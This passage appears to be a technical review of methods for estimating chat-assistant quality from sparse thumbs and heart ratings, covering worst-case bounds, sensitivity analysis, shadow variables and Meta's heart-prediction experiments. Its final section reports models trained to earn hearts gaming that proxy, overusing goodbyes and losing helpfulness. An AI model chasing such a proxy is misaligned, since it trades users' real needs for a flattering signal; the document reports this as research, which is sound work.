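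Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found that such weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude for agents that shop online, answer questions or do simulated household tasks. They instead trained a model to simulate what the agent would see after each action, let the new agent act in the simulation and averaged the predicted scores. Over six tests, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings, compared with 0.48 for the best reweighting method. Five of the tests ranked only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random, so the individual correlations are very uncertain.

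The simulated environments were websites and task programs with built-in scores. For a health coach, the model would have to predict what users write next and how satisfied they are, learning about satisfaction from the same incomplete ratings.

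## Estimating answer quality from thumbs ratings alone

The health coach's users rated 80% of its replies. Chat assistants usually get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on at most a few percent of their replies, so any estimate of quality depends mainly on what the users who didn't rate them thought.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies, and users click thumbs-up on 30 and thumbs-down on 20. Let $q$ be the share of replies that satisfy the user, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user react. If every click reports the user's opinion correctly, then on average

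$$1000\,q\,r_+ = 30, \qquad 1000\,(1-q)\,r_- = 20.$$

These are two equations with three unknowns, and very different assistants satisfy both.

| Quality | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 3.75% | 10% |

### Bounds that assume nothing about silent users

The counts do rule out a few values. If all 950 silent users were dissatisfied, quality is 3%, and if all of them were satisfied, it is 98%. In general,

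$$P(Y=1, R=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; P(Y=1, R=1) + P(R=0),$$

so the gap between the bounds equals the share of replies without feedback.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the intervals were too wide to be useful. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) answers that a wide interval is sometimes all the data support. He considers the missing-at-random assumption "rarely" credible for observational data, and recommends starting from the bounds and adding assumptions one at a time, each of which narrows the interval but makes it less credible.

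*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) does this for a US presidential poll from summer 2024. The pollsters tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a rate of 1.4%. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump. Each margin below is the largest typical error (root mean squared error) that the given assumption allows.

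| Assumption about voters who did not respond | Estimate for Trump | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | 1.3 |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 |
| Trump's support is 0 to 10 points lower than among respondents | 49.5% | 5.1 |

Pollsters usually try to fix nonresponse by weighting groups such as age bands to their true sizes. Dominitz and Manski show that this leaves the worst-case interval just as wide, because the silent members of each group could still all prefer the same candidate. Sorting an assistant's conversations by topic doesn't narrow the interval either, for the same reason. A company has to make some assumption about the silent users before its other information can help. If it could defend the claim that between 50% and 90% of the unrated replies were good, quality in the example would lie between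 50.5% and 88.5%.

### One ratio to vary

Rearranged, the ratio formula from the warmer-assistant example has only one unknown besides quality, the ratio $\kappa = r_-/r_+$ of the two reaction rates:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} \times \kappa.$$

A *sensitivity analysis* recalculates a result for a range of values of something the data cannot determine. For 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, it gives:

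| Dissatisfied users' reaction rate relative to satisfied users' ($\kappa$) | Quality |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 94% |

The ratio cannot exceed about 33 here, because at that point every dissatisfied user has clicked and quality is at its upper bound of 98%. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* describes a variant in which the analyst varies the difference in averages between silent people and the rest.

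Evidence on the value of $\kappa$ is scarce because estimating it requires grading replies that users didn't rate. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, graded such replies for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Users liked about 2% of its replies and disliked another 2%. Groups of three crowdworkers judged samples of liked, disliked and unrated replies, and found 82.5% of the unrated ones good.

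Weighting those judgements by the number of replies in each category gives an overall quality of about 82%, but only 48% of the clicks were thumbs-up. Users reacted to about 6.8% of the bad replies and 3.3% of the good ones, so $\kappa$ was about 2.1. Even with this value, the formula raises the estimate only from 48% to 66%. The remaining gap arises because the crowdworkers approved of about half the replies that users had disliked. Some users may have clicked carelessly or been testing the bot. The crowdworkers may also have been unable to tell what the users wanted, in which case 82% is too high. Both the formula and the 3% and 98% bounds assume that clicks are accurate.

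### Topic clusters and simulated clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco propose a way to get a single estimate. They sort conversations by topic and describe users' reactions using *prior distributions*, which assign in advance a plausibility to each value of an unknown.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four replies to each prompt from 1 to 10. They used 5,000 prompts with 20,000 replies and counted a score of 7 or more as good, which gave a true quality of 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated thumbs clicks. In each topic, satisfied users reacted at a rate between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users reacted up to ten times as often. About 16.7% of replies got a click, well above the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan give for live systems.

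To find topics, the researchers converted each prompt into a numerical vector and looked for dense groups of similar prompts. This produced 18 topics. They dropped the 2,442 prompts that didn't fit any group, along with their 9,768 replies, nearly half the data. They reasoned that scattered, unrelated prompts can't support an estimate of their own. On a live assistant, though, the resulting estimate would cover only the common kinds of request, and the assistant may do worse on the unusual ones.

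The main models are *hierarchical*. They give each topic its own quality but assume that these qualities come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a topic with few clicks also uses data from the other topics. The models differ mainly in what they assume about reaction rates.

| Method | Assumption about reaction rates | Estimated quality (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive average | Same for all users | 26% |
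| Inverse weighting by topic | Same for all users within a topic | 38% |
| Basic hierarchical model | Same for all users within a topic | 36% (33% to 40%) |
| Shared-rates model | Depend on satisfaction but not on topic | 85% (83% to 86%) |
| Weak priors | Depend on satisfaction and topic | 30% (14% to 53%) |
| Informed priors | Depend on both, with typical values set in advance | 55% (38% to 72%) |

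Inverse weighting falls short for the same reason as it did with recommenders: it accepts the thumbs-up share within each topic at face value.

The shared-rates model makes quality solvable by assuming that reaction rates are the same in every topic, but its estimates can be badly wrong if they differ. Suppose two topics have 1,000 replies each, with quality of 80% in the first and 40% in the second. If 5% of satisfied users give a thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down, the first topic gets 40 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, and the second gets 20 and 60. Because the rates are the same in both topics, we can correctly solve for the two reaction rates and two quality levels from these four counts. But if 8% of satisfied users in the second topic react, it gets 32 thumbs-up. Solving the same equations then gives quality estimates of 91% and 73%, which average 82%, while the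 true average is 60%.

Reaction rates could easily vary in this way. *Working with AI* (2025), which studies what people use Microsoft's Copilot for, warns that users doing some tasks may be more critical than users doing others. It therefore supplements thumbs data with a language model's judgement of whether each task was completed.

Adding topics doesn't help if the rates can vary by topic, because each topic adds two counts and three unknowns. How well a model fits the counts also doesn't show whether its quality estimate is accurate. Morandi and Viswanathan found that the basic model and the one with informed priors predicted held-out counts almost equally well, although their quality estimates differ by 18 points.

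The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times with new reaction rates and clicks. The 95% intervals from the model with informed priors contained the true quality every time, and those from the basic model never did. The basic model's intervals were typically 6 points wide, and its estimates were typically about 26 points too low.

### Where the priors come from

Morandi and Viswanathan conclude that limited, general knowledge of how people use thumbs buttons is enough to recover answer quality. The simulation succeeded 50 times out of 50, but this is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears.

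The prior for satisfied users' reaction rate is centred on 7%, the midpoint of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%. The researchers say they calibrated this default for the simulator. Much of the estimate's accuracy comes from that choice. Users clicked thumbs-up on about 4.4% of all replies, and dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 62%, almost exactly the true quality, without any topics or hierarchical model. With a prior centred on 5% or 10%, the same division would have given 87% or 44%.

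The second prior is centred at $\kappa = 2.5$. Applying that value to the pooled clicks gives a quality of 47%. The model's estimate of 55% is a compromise between 47% and 62%. The estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs, which Morandi and Viswanathan attribute to the width of the priors. A more specific reason is probably that the simulator's typical ratio was about 3.2, above the prior's centre of 2.5.

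The 50 runs also all used the same replies, so the true quality was 62.5% each time. The model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, and a fixed interval from 40% to 80%, chosen without looking at any data, would also have contained the true quality in all 50 runs. The test shows that the model's intervals are reliable when its priors suit the users, but not whether they can be used to tell a good assistant from a bad one or what happens when the priors are wrong.

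A smaller test did vary how strongly satisfaction affected the clicks. When dissatisfied users reacted up to 30 times as often as satisfied ones, the model was off by 13 points and the naive average by 43. When both groups reacted at the same rate, the model was still off by about 13 points, but the naive average by only 2.5. Using the priors is therefore likely to give a better estimate than the naive average if $\kappa$ is large, but a worse one if it is near 1.

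A company with a live assistant has no simulator to calibrate against. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that it read the priors off its dashboard, by setting $r_+$ to twice the thumbs-up rate and $\kappa$ to the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. They acknowledge that this assumes quality is near 50%, but consider the assumption harmless because the priors are wide. Putting their value of $\kappa$ into the earlier formula gives

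$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} \times \frac{\text{thumbs-down}}{\text{thumbs-up}} = 1,$$

so the centre of the priors implies a quality of 50% for every assistant, whatever its users clicked. Wide priors make the interval wider, but they don't supply the missing information. In the researchers' own example, twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up is compatible with any $\kappa$ from 0.9 to 4.7 if quality is between 30% and 70%. The uncertainty about $\kappa$ is the uncertainty about quality in another form.

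The defaults also fit other datasets poorly. In the Google coding logs, only 0.6% of turns had any thumbs click. If 7% of satisfied users had reacted, at most 9% of turns could have been satisfactory. Morandi and Viswanathan also expect thumbs-down to outnumber thumbs-up, but in the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, 79.8% of about 564,000 ratings were positive. That could mean that most users were satisfied, that satisfied users clicked more readily, or both.

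The researchers acknowledge that the true labels are another limitation. The labels come from GPT-4, and the simulated users always agree with GPT-4 when they click, whereas BlenderBot's users often disagreed with the people who graded its replies.

Morandi and Viswanathan's 83% figure for a live deployment comes from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. Morandi and Viswanathan describe that paper's core method as the basic hierarchical model, whose intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs. If that model produced the 83%, the figure depends on the assumption that satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback at the same rate within each topic.

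### How much reaction rates must differ to reverse a comparison

A company choosing between two assistants can get by with less than the value of $\kappa$. *On the impact of nonresponse in logistic regression* explains why by analogy with medical studies that deliberately recruit more sick people than a random sample would contain. Such recruitment distorts the overall rate of illness but not the odds ratio between two groups, provided it works the same way in both. For policies A and B,

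$$\frac{\text{B's ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down}}{\text{A's ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down}} = \frac{\text{B's odds of satisfaction}}{\text{A's odds of satisfaction}} \times \frac{\kappa_A}{\kappa_B}.$$

If B has the higher thumbs-up share, the ranking is wrong only when $\kappa_A/\kappa_B$ exceeds the left-hand side. The table gives that threshold for a policy A with a 60% share.

| B's thumbs-up share | $\kappa_A/\kappa_B$ above which A is really better |
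|---|---|
| 62% | 1.09 |
| 65% | 1.24 |
| 70% | 1.56 |
| 80% | 2.67 |

A two-point lead therefore disappears if the ratio of reaction rates differs by 9% between the policies, and a change of tone might well cause that difference. In the earlier example of a warmer assistant, the threshold was 1.91 (1.57 to 2.32 after allowing for sampling error), and the invented reaction rates gave a $\kappa_A/\kappa_B$ of 2.4.

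Morandi and Viswanathan say that their priors carry over to new versions of a system as long as the thumbs buttons stay the same. If $\kappa$ does stay the same within each topic, the raw shares already rank two versions correctly within that topic. If $\kappa$ changes, using the same prior for both versions hides the change.

Clinical statisticians let the assumption about missing outcomes differ between the two arms of a trial. *Missing data and sensitivity analysis for binary data* gives each arm its own missingness parameter. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, do the same for 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Among patients with known outcomes, those on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on placebo. Filling in the missing outcomes in the drug's favour raised this ratio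 to 2.42, and filling them in against the drug lowered it to 0.94. The drug's benefit remained under every assumption they tried except the worst case. But only two of the trials were missing many outcomes, and even those had results for at least half their patients. With thumbs data, the best and worst cases are too far apart to support a conclusion.

An operator with only thumbs counts could defensibly report the counts, the worst-case bounds, and the range of quality for a stated range of $\kappa$. In the example of 1,000 replies, the operator might report quality as "60% to 88% if dissatisfied users are between one and five times as likely to react as satisfied users". The operator would have to justify the range of $\kappa$ with outside evidence, such as a follow-up survey of silent users or a shadow variable like the user's next message. For a comparison, the operator should also report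 the threshold at which the order reverses.

The company may still have to decide before it has such evidence. Manski recommends the *minimax-regret* rule, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose the company is confident that $\kappa$ lies between 1 and 4 for both policies in the warmer-assistant example. A's quality is then between 44% and 76%, and B's between 60% and 86%. B could be at most 16 points worse than A, while A could be up to 42 points worse than B, so the rule selects B. This is the wrong choice in the example, where B's true quality is 5 points lower than A's.

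## Using the user's next step to recover missing feedback

Counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give two equations for three unknowns. A shadow variable can supply the missing equation. One candidate is the user's next step, since a chat log shows after every reply whether the user repeated the question, moved on or left.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers gave no assessment, possibly because of what they thought of the child. The researchers also had separate reports from parents. A parent's report tends to agree with the teacher's view but is unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given view responds, so it provides information about what the teachers who didn't respond would have written.

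For an assistant, let $Z$ be the user's next step. It must meet two conditions, among turns with the same context and reply:

- *Relevance*: $Z$ is related to satisfaction $Y$.
- *Exclusion*: among equally satisfied users, $Z$ is unrelated to whether they leave feedback, or $Z \perp R \mid Y, X, A$.

A company can check relevance on its rated turns, but it can't use its logs to check exclusion because it doesn't know how satisfied the users who left no rating were.

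### An example with repeated questions

Policy A, the hypothetical assistant from earlier, satisfied 7,000 of its 10,000 users, but only 44% of the reactions it received were thumbs-up. Suppose satisfied users repeat their question 20% of the time and dissatisfied users 70% of the time, whether or not they leave a reaction.

| | Repeat the question | Move on | Share who repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
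| Thumbs-up | 70 | 280 | 20% |
| Thumbs-down | 315 | 135 | 70% |
| No reaction | 3,115 | 6,085 | 34% |
| All users | 3,500 | 6,500 | 35% |

The company sees the 20% and the 70% among users who clicked, and exclusion lets it apply the same rates to everyone else. It then looks for a score for each next step, such that the scores average 1 among satisfied users and 0 among dissatisfied ones:

$$0.2\,b_{\text{repeat}} + 0.8\,b_{\text{move on}} = 1, \qquad 0.7\,b_{\text{repeat}} + 0.3\,b_{\text{move on}} = 0.$$

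The solution gives a score of −0.6 to a repeat and 1.4 to moving on. Statisticians call such a set of scores a *bridge function*. Neither score makes sense as one person's satisfaction, but the company only needs the average. The average over all users is 0.35 × (−0.6) + 0.65 × 1.4 = 70%, which is policy A's true value.

The thumbs counts alone could also mean that all users are equally likely to leave a thumbs rating and only 4,375 are satisfied. In that case, 48% of all users would repeat their question. Only 35% do, so the company can reject this explanation.

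Using the next step as an ordinary predictive feature would not have worked. Among users who clicked, 18% of those who repeated and 67% of those who moved on gave a thumbs-up. Applying these shares to all users gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 50%. The estimate relies on silent repeaters being no more satisfied than repeaters who clicked, but in this example 43% of silent repeaters are satisfied.

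### Completeness and weak signals

The two equations have exactly one solution because the table of next steps is invertible:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the table is a level of satisfaction and each column is a next step. If satisfied and dissatisfied users repeated equally often, the rows would be identical and the equations would have no solution. The general requirement, *completeness*, is that the next steps distinguish every level of satisfaction from every combination of the others. Wei and colleagues show that if there are as many next steps as levels of satisfaction, completeness holds exactly when the table is invertible. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a shadow variable to identify the full distribution of the data.

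With five-star ratings, the company would need at least five kinds of next step, so "repeat" and "move on" would not be enough. Those two could still narrow the range of possible average ratings. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) simulated a six-point scale with a yes/no signal, where people with extreme opinions were the most likely to respond. The true average was 3.90, and the signal narrowed the possible range to 3.89–4.13. They call a variable that meets the exclusion condition but need not satisfy completeness a *weak shadow variable*.

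Even an invertible table can give an estimate too imprecise to be useful. If satisfied users repeated 30% of the time and dissatisfied users 40%, the scores would be −6 for a repeat and 4 for no repeat, and an error of one percentage point in the overall repeat rate would move the estimate by ten points. Estimating the two groups' repeat rates from a limited number of clicks adds further error. With 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, the standard error for policy A would be about 6 points if those rates were 20% and 70%, and about 35 points if they were 30% and 40%.

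*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) measured how a weak shadow variable affects error in simulations with 500 observations. When the shadow variable had a correlation of 0.5 with the unexplained part of the outcome, a method that avoids inverse weights had a typical error of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for ignoring the missing data. When the correlation was 0.05, the method's error rose to 0.73, which was worse than ignoring the missing data. Adding a penalty to stabilize the method reduced that error to 0.46, barely better than ignoring the missing data.

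Bücker recommends testing how much the shadow variable improves a prediction of the recorded outcomes, and treating a chi-squared statistic below 10 per degree of freedom as a warning. The statistic is about 200 for Policy A's clicks and about 2 for the weaker example, which has 100 clicks of each kind.

### Users who click instead of repeating

Now suppose that dissatisfied users never both click thumbs-down and repeat the question. Overall, 70% of them still repeat, but none of the 450 who click do. The company sees a repeat rate of 20% after a thumbs-up and 0% after a thumbs-down, so solving its equations gives a score of 5 for a repeat and 0 for moving on, as if repeating were a sign of satisfaction. The estimated satisfaction is then 0.35 × 5 = 175%.

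The company would notice an impossible figure, but a milder version of the same behaviour would go undetected. If half of the users who click thumbs-down also repeat the question, the estimate is 50%. If angry users are more likely both to click and to repeat, and 90% of those who click also repeat, the estimate is 79%. Both figures look reasonable, and a larger log would give the same results.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to allow for such errors. Their method assumes that, among equally satisfied users, the odds of staying silent for those who repeat and for those who move on each differ from the group's average odds by at most a stated factor. With the counts in policy A's table, a factor of 1.2 puts satisfaction between 62% and 78%, and a factor of 1.5 puts it between 50% and 88%. Without data on the next step, the counts allow any value from 3.5% to 95.5%. The analyst still has to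 justify the factor, and even the narrower range is too wide to distinguish policy A from policy B, since their true values are only five points apart.

### People who leave and do not return

The two main papers that apply shadow variables to off-policy evaluation test their methods on simulations and hospital records, not on data from a chat assistant.

Wang and colleagues study people who drop out partway through a series of decisions. When a person leaves after an action, the record lacks the outcome of that action, the person's next state and everything later. They aim to estimate what a policy's value would have been if nobody had left.

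Their proof that ordinary estimates can remain valid despite dropout has an intuitive explanation. Suppose users leave more often after long replies, whether or not they liked the replies. Those who stay after a long reply are then typical of everyone who received one, so the analyst can learn the effect of long replies from them. If people instead leave because a reply satisfied them, those who stay are less satisfied than those who left.

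For the second case, Wang and colleagues give each remaining observation a weight of one over its probability of remaining. That probability may depend on the outcome, so they use a shadow variable to estimate it. Let $R_{t+1}=1$ if the person is still present at the next step, and let $\lambda_t$ be the probability of dropping out. They choose the dropout model so that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{R_{t+1}}{1-\lambda_t}-1\right)h(X_t,A_t,Z_t)\right]=0,$$

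where $h$ can be, for example, an indicator for each value of the shadow variable. In other words, within each group that the shadow variable defines, the weighted number of people who stayed must match the number there were before anyone left.

The same method works for policy A's clicks. If each thumbs-up has weight $w_+$ and each thumbs-down has weight $w_-$, the weighted clicks must add up to 3500 for the repeaters and 6500 for the others, so $70w_+ + 315w_- = 3500$ and $280w_+ + 135w_- = 6500$. The solution is $w_+ = 20$ and $w_- \approx 6.67$, the inverses of the true reaction rates of 5% and 15%.

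With dropout, however, the user's next step is part of what is missing, so the shadow variable has to come from before the person left. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, it was a feature of the current state that the dropout rule did not use, and people with better outcomes dropped out more often. With 500 simulated people and ten steps, ignoring dropout gave an average error of −0.60, and reweighting reduced it to −0.02. Doubling the number of people barely changed either error, but the 95% intervals that ignored dropout became narrower, and their coverage of the true value fell from 90% to 82%. With reweighting, coverage went from 98% to 94%.

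The hospital data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and covered patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 72% of them lacked a complete record of the 48-hour study period, mostly because they left intensive care early. Wang and colleagues chose the patient's previous score on a consciousness scale as the shadow variable. They argue that it helps predict the patient's present health but doesn't affect discharge once present health is known. The second claim is debatable, since a doctor might keep a patient longer after a recent bad score.

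On the original records, reweighting raised the estimates only slightly, and nobody knows the true values. Wang and colleagues therefore took 4,490 complete records and deleted parts of them using a known rule under which more alert patients left earlier. They evaluated the doctors' usual treatment and three reinforcement-learning policies.

| Policy | Complete records | Dropout ignored | Reweighted |
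|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Deep Q-network | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling Q-network | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Reweighting removed most of the error in every row, but it did not change the ranking, because ignoring dropout had lowered all four values by similar amounts. The 95% intervals after reweighting were at least 1.9 wide, much wider than the gaps between the learned policies. The deletion rule did not depend on the previous consciousness score, so the test could not show whether real doctors ignore that score.

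The method works better when people abandon a service than when they end a conversation. A discharged patient still has a state of health after the hospital stops measuring it. But a user who got an answer and closed the window may have had nothing more to ask, in which case there are no later turns to recover.

### The next state as a stand-in for the reward

Wei and colleagues consider a situation closer to thumbs ratings, in which the outcome of a step is often missing but the log always contains the next state. They use that state as the shadow variable and look for a bridge function that satisfies

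$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(X_t,A_t,X_{t+1})\mid Y_t,X_t,A_t\big]=Y_t.$$

Exclusion lets the researchers fit the function on steps with a recorded outcome. They train one model to produce the scores and another to find combinations of state, action and outcome where the average score is wrong. They then fill in the missing outcomes and work backwards from the last step to get the policy's value. They don't need to model why outcomes are missing.

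For single turns of an assistant, a bridge function would remove the rating propensity from the estimator with two weights:

$$\hat{V}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_j\mid X_j)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(A_j\mid X_j)}\,b(X_j,A_j,Z_j).$$

In the earlier example, where the old assistant gave a reply 1% of the time and 0.6% of users rated it, the largest weight would drop from nearly 17,000 to 100. The company would still need enough clicks to fit $b$, and the old assistant would still need to have given the replies in question.

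In simulations with 64 to 2,048 eight-step sequences, the bridge method had the lowest error at every sample size, whether 20%, 40% or 80% of outcomes were missing. Its advantage was large when the outcome was a curved function of the states. With 512 sequences and 20% missing, its mean squared error was around 0.01, compared with more than 0.1 for every alternative. When the outcome was a clipped linear function and 80% were missing, two simpler methods did about as well. These simulations favour the bridge method because the two states and the action determined the outcome almost completely. In the curved version, the remaining noise was at most 0.1 on a scale of about 1.

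Wei and colleagues also used sepsis records from MIMIC-III, covering 13,943 patients over ten four-hour steps. The reward was the drop in an organ failure score. No rewards were missing, so the researchers deleted some, removing low ones more often.

| Share of rewards missing | All rewards known | Bridge function | Reweighting | Missing rewards ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 |
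| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 |

The figures computed with all rewards known decline because the target policy reduces doses after a missing reward. The bridge function was the most accurate method in every row. The reweighting method adapts one that Wang and colleagues designed for dropout, so its poor results here are weak evidence of how well the original works for dropout.

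When 80% of rewards are missing, Wei and colleagues' estimate is more than twice the true figure, although they describe it as close even when many rewards are missing. For thumbs ratings, the missing share is usually above 95%. The hospital data also make the task unusually easy, because the recorded states include the organ-failure score and an analyst could recover every deleted reward by subtracting one score from the next. A user's next message is much weaker evidence of satisfaction than these scores are of the deleted rewards.

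### Retries, follow-ups and return visits

Follow-up messages probably meet the relevance condition, and in Google's coding logs they contained praise or complaints far more often than users clicked thumbs up or down. Liu and colleagues searched two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, for negative feedback in users' next messages, counting requests for more detail as negative. They found this feedback to be a noisy signal for training models. A noisy signal can still serve as a shadow variable if the noise is the same for users who click and users who don't, but it makes the estimate less precise.

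Their approach needs a next message, so it omits anyone who leaves after the reply. An evaluation would have to count leaving as a next step too, although an ambiguous one. Finer categories than good and bad would also help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model sort users' responses into several patterns, which could in principle distinguish more levels of satisfaction.

A retry means different things in different tasks. Someone debugging code usually asks again because the first fix failed, while someone collecting slogans may ask again because the first batch was good. The company would need to estimate the rates separately for each kind of task, with fewer clicks to base each estimate on.

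Exclusion is the harder condition to meet. Users may type a complaint instead of clicking a button, as in the example that gave 175%, and talkative users may do both. The click can also change the next step, but the method of Wei and colleagues requires that it have no such effect. For instance, if a thumbs-down opens a comment box, the user may complain there instead of in the chat. Return visits have a similar problem because regular users have more reason to come back and may also be more willing to give feedback, regardless of how satisfied they were with a particular reply. Recording how often each person used the assistant before would remove part of that connection.

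A company's own design choices can also violate the condition. A credit-scoring study that Bücker reanalysed had no usable shadow variable because the lender had selected applicants using the same characteristics that predicted repayment. An assistant that asks for a rating whenever it detects a repeated question would create the same problem.

Chen and colleagues replace the user's next step with a language model's reading of the conversation. They tested this on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which annotators had rated from one to five stars. Language models playing customers with different personalities then decided whether to leave a rating. Without a shadow variable, the average rating could be narrowed only to a range 2.05 stars wide. Using the model's readings as the shadow variable reduced the range to 0.23 stars, and its midpoint was off by 0.06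 stars on average. The best readings came from asking the model narrow, factual questions, such as whether a neutral auditor would consider the issue resolved. Asking it to imitate the particular customer made the exclusion assumption less plausible, because personality also affects who leaves a rating.

Of these tests, this one is the closest to a chat assistant, but it was easier than a test on a real assistant would be. A range of 2.05 stars means that about half of the simulated customers left ratings. Among dialogues with the same rating, the chance of a response varied with the model's reading by less than 4.5 percentage points on average. That departure from exclusion is small when half of customers respond, but it would be very large at a 3% response rate. Since language models produced both the responses and the readings, the experiment can't show whether real customers' decisions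 to rate would satisfy exclusion.

Changing the assistant can also change what a user's next step means. Suppose policy B's warmer tone encourages conversation, so its satisfied users repeat or rephrase their questions 30% of the time instead of 20%, while dissatisfied users still do so 70% of the time. If B satisfies 65% of its users, using A's scores of −0.6 and 1.4 would give an estimate of only 52%. The company would have to estimate new scores from B's clicks, which it can't do until some users have tried B.

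## Reaction counts in live tests at Meta and OpenAI

To collect clicks on a new version of its assistant, a company could randomly assign some users to it and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Meta and OpenAI have both described such live tests.

### Predicting hearts at Meta AI

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts to evaluate and train new versions of its language model.

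The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to long-term satisfaction, they compared the reactions people gave on their first day with whether they were still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for first-day activity, such as the number of prompts. When a user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

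This is weak evidence for choosing a target. People who already like a product tend to give hearts and to come back, so the comparison can't show that earning more hearts makes anyone return. Ten percentage points is also 100 times the average heart rate, and the largest increase Meta later achieved was 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the same odds ratio would imply that an increase of that size raises the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

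The researchers then trained a model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a reply gets a heart. Its input is up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt and the reply. They trained it on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that it had 100,000 replies with hearts. They labeled every other reply zero. No labels are missing, because Meta knows whether each reply got a heart. The missing-data problem arises only when someone uses the heart rate to measure satisfaction.

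When comparing a reply that received a heart reaction with one that didn't, P[Love] scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It is poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalizes refusals even when refusing was right.

To test P[Love] as an offline evaluator, Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts. They compared each version's average score with the change in its rate of heart reactions in a live A/B test, and found a correlation of 0.95. Because there were only ten versions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even the low end is impressive, since most of the estimators in earlier sections were tried only on simulations or fixed datasets. The test shows only that P[Love] can forecast hearts, so using it to forecast satisfaction would need separate evidence. The researchers advise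 using it alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone.

### Two versions trained to earn hearts

Next, the researchers used P[Love] as a training signal. They trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], and randomly assigned each user to one version. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

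| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert annotators' choices between pairs of replies. If the model's assumptions about the scores hold, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues write in the introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which describes the aggressive version too favorably. They prefer the moderate version.

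P[Love] predicted larger gains than the live test found. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. One likely reason is that these versions were trained to score well on P[Love], unlike the ten versions used to calculate the 0.95 correlation. Training a model to raise a score tends to produce replies that the score overrates.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The aggressive version overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

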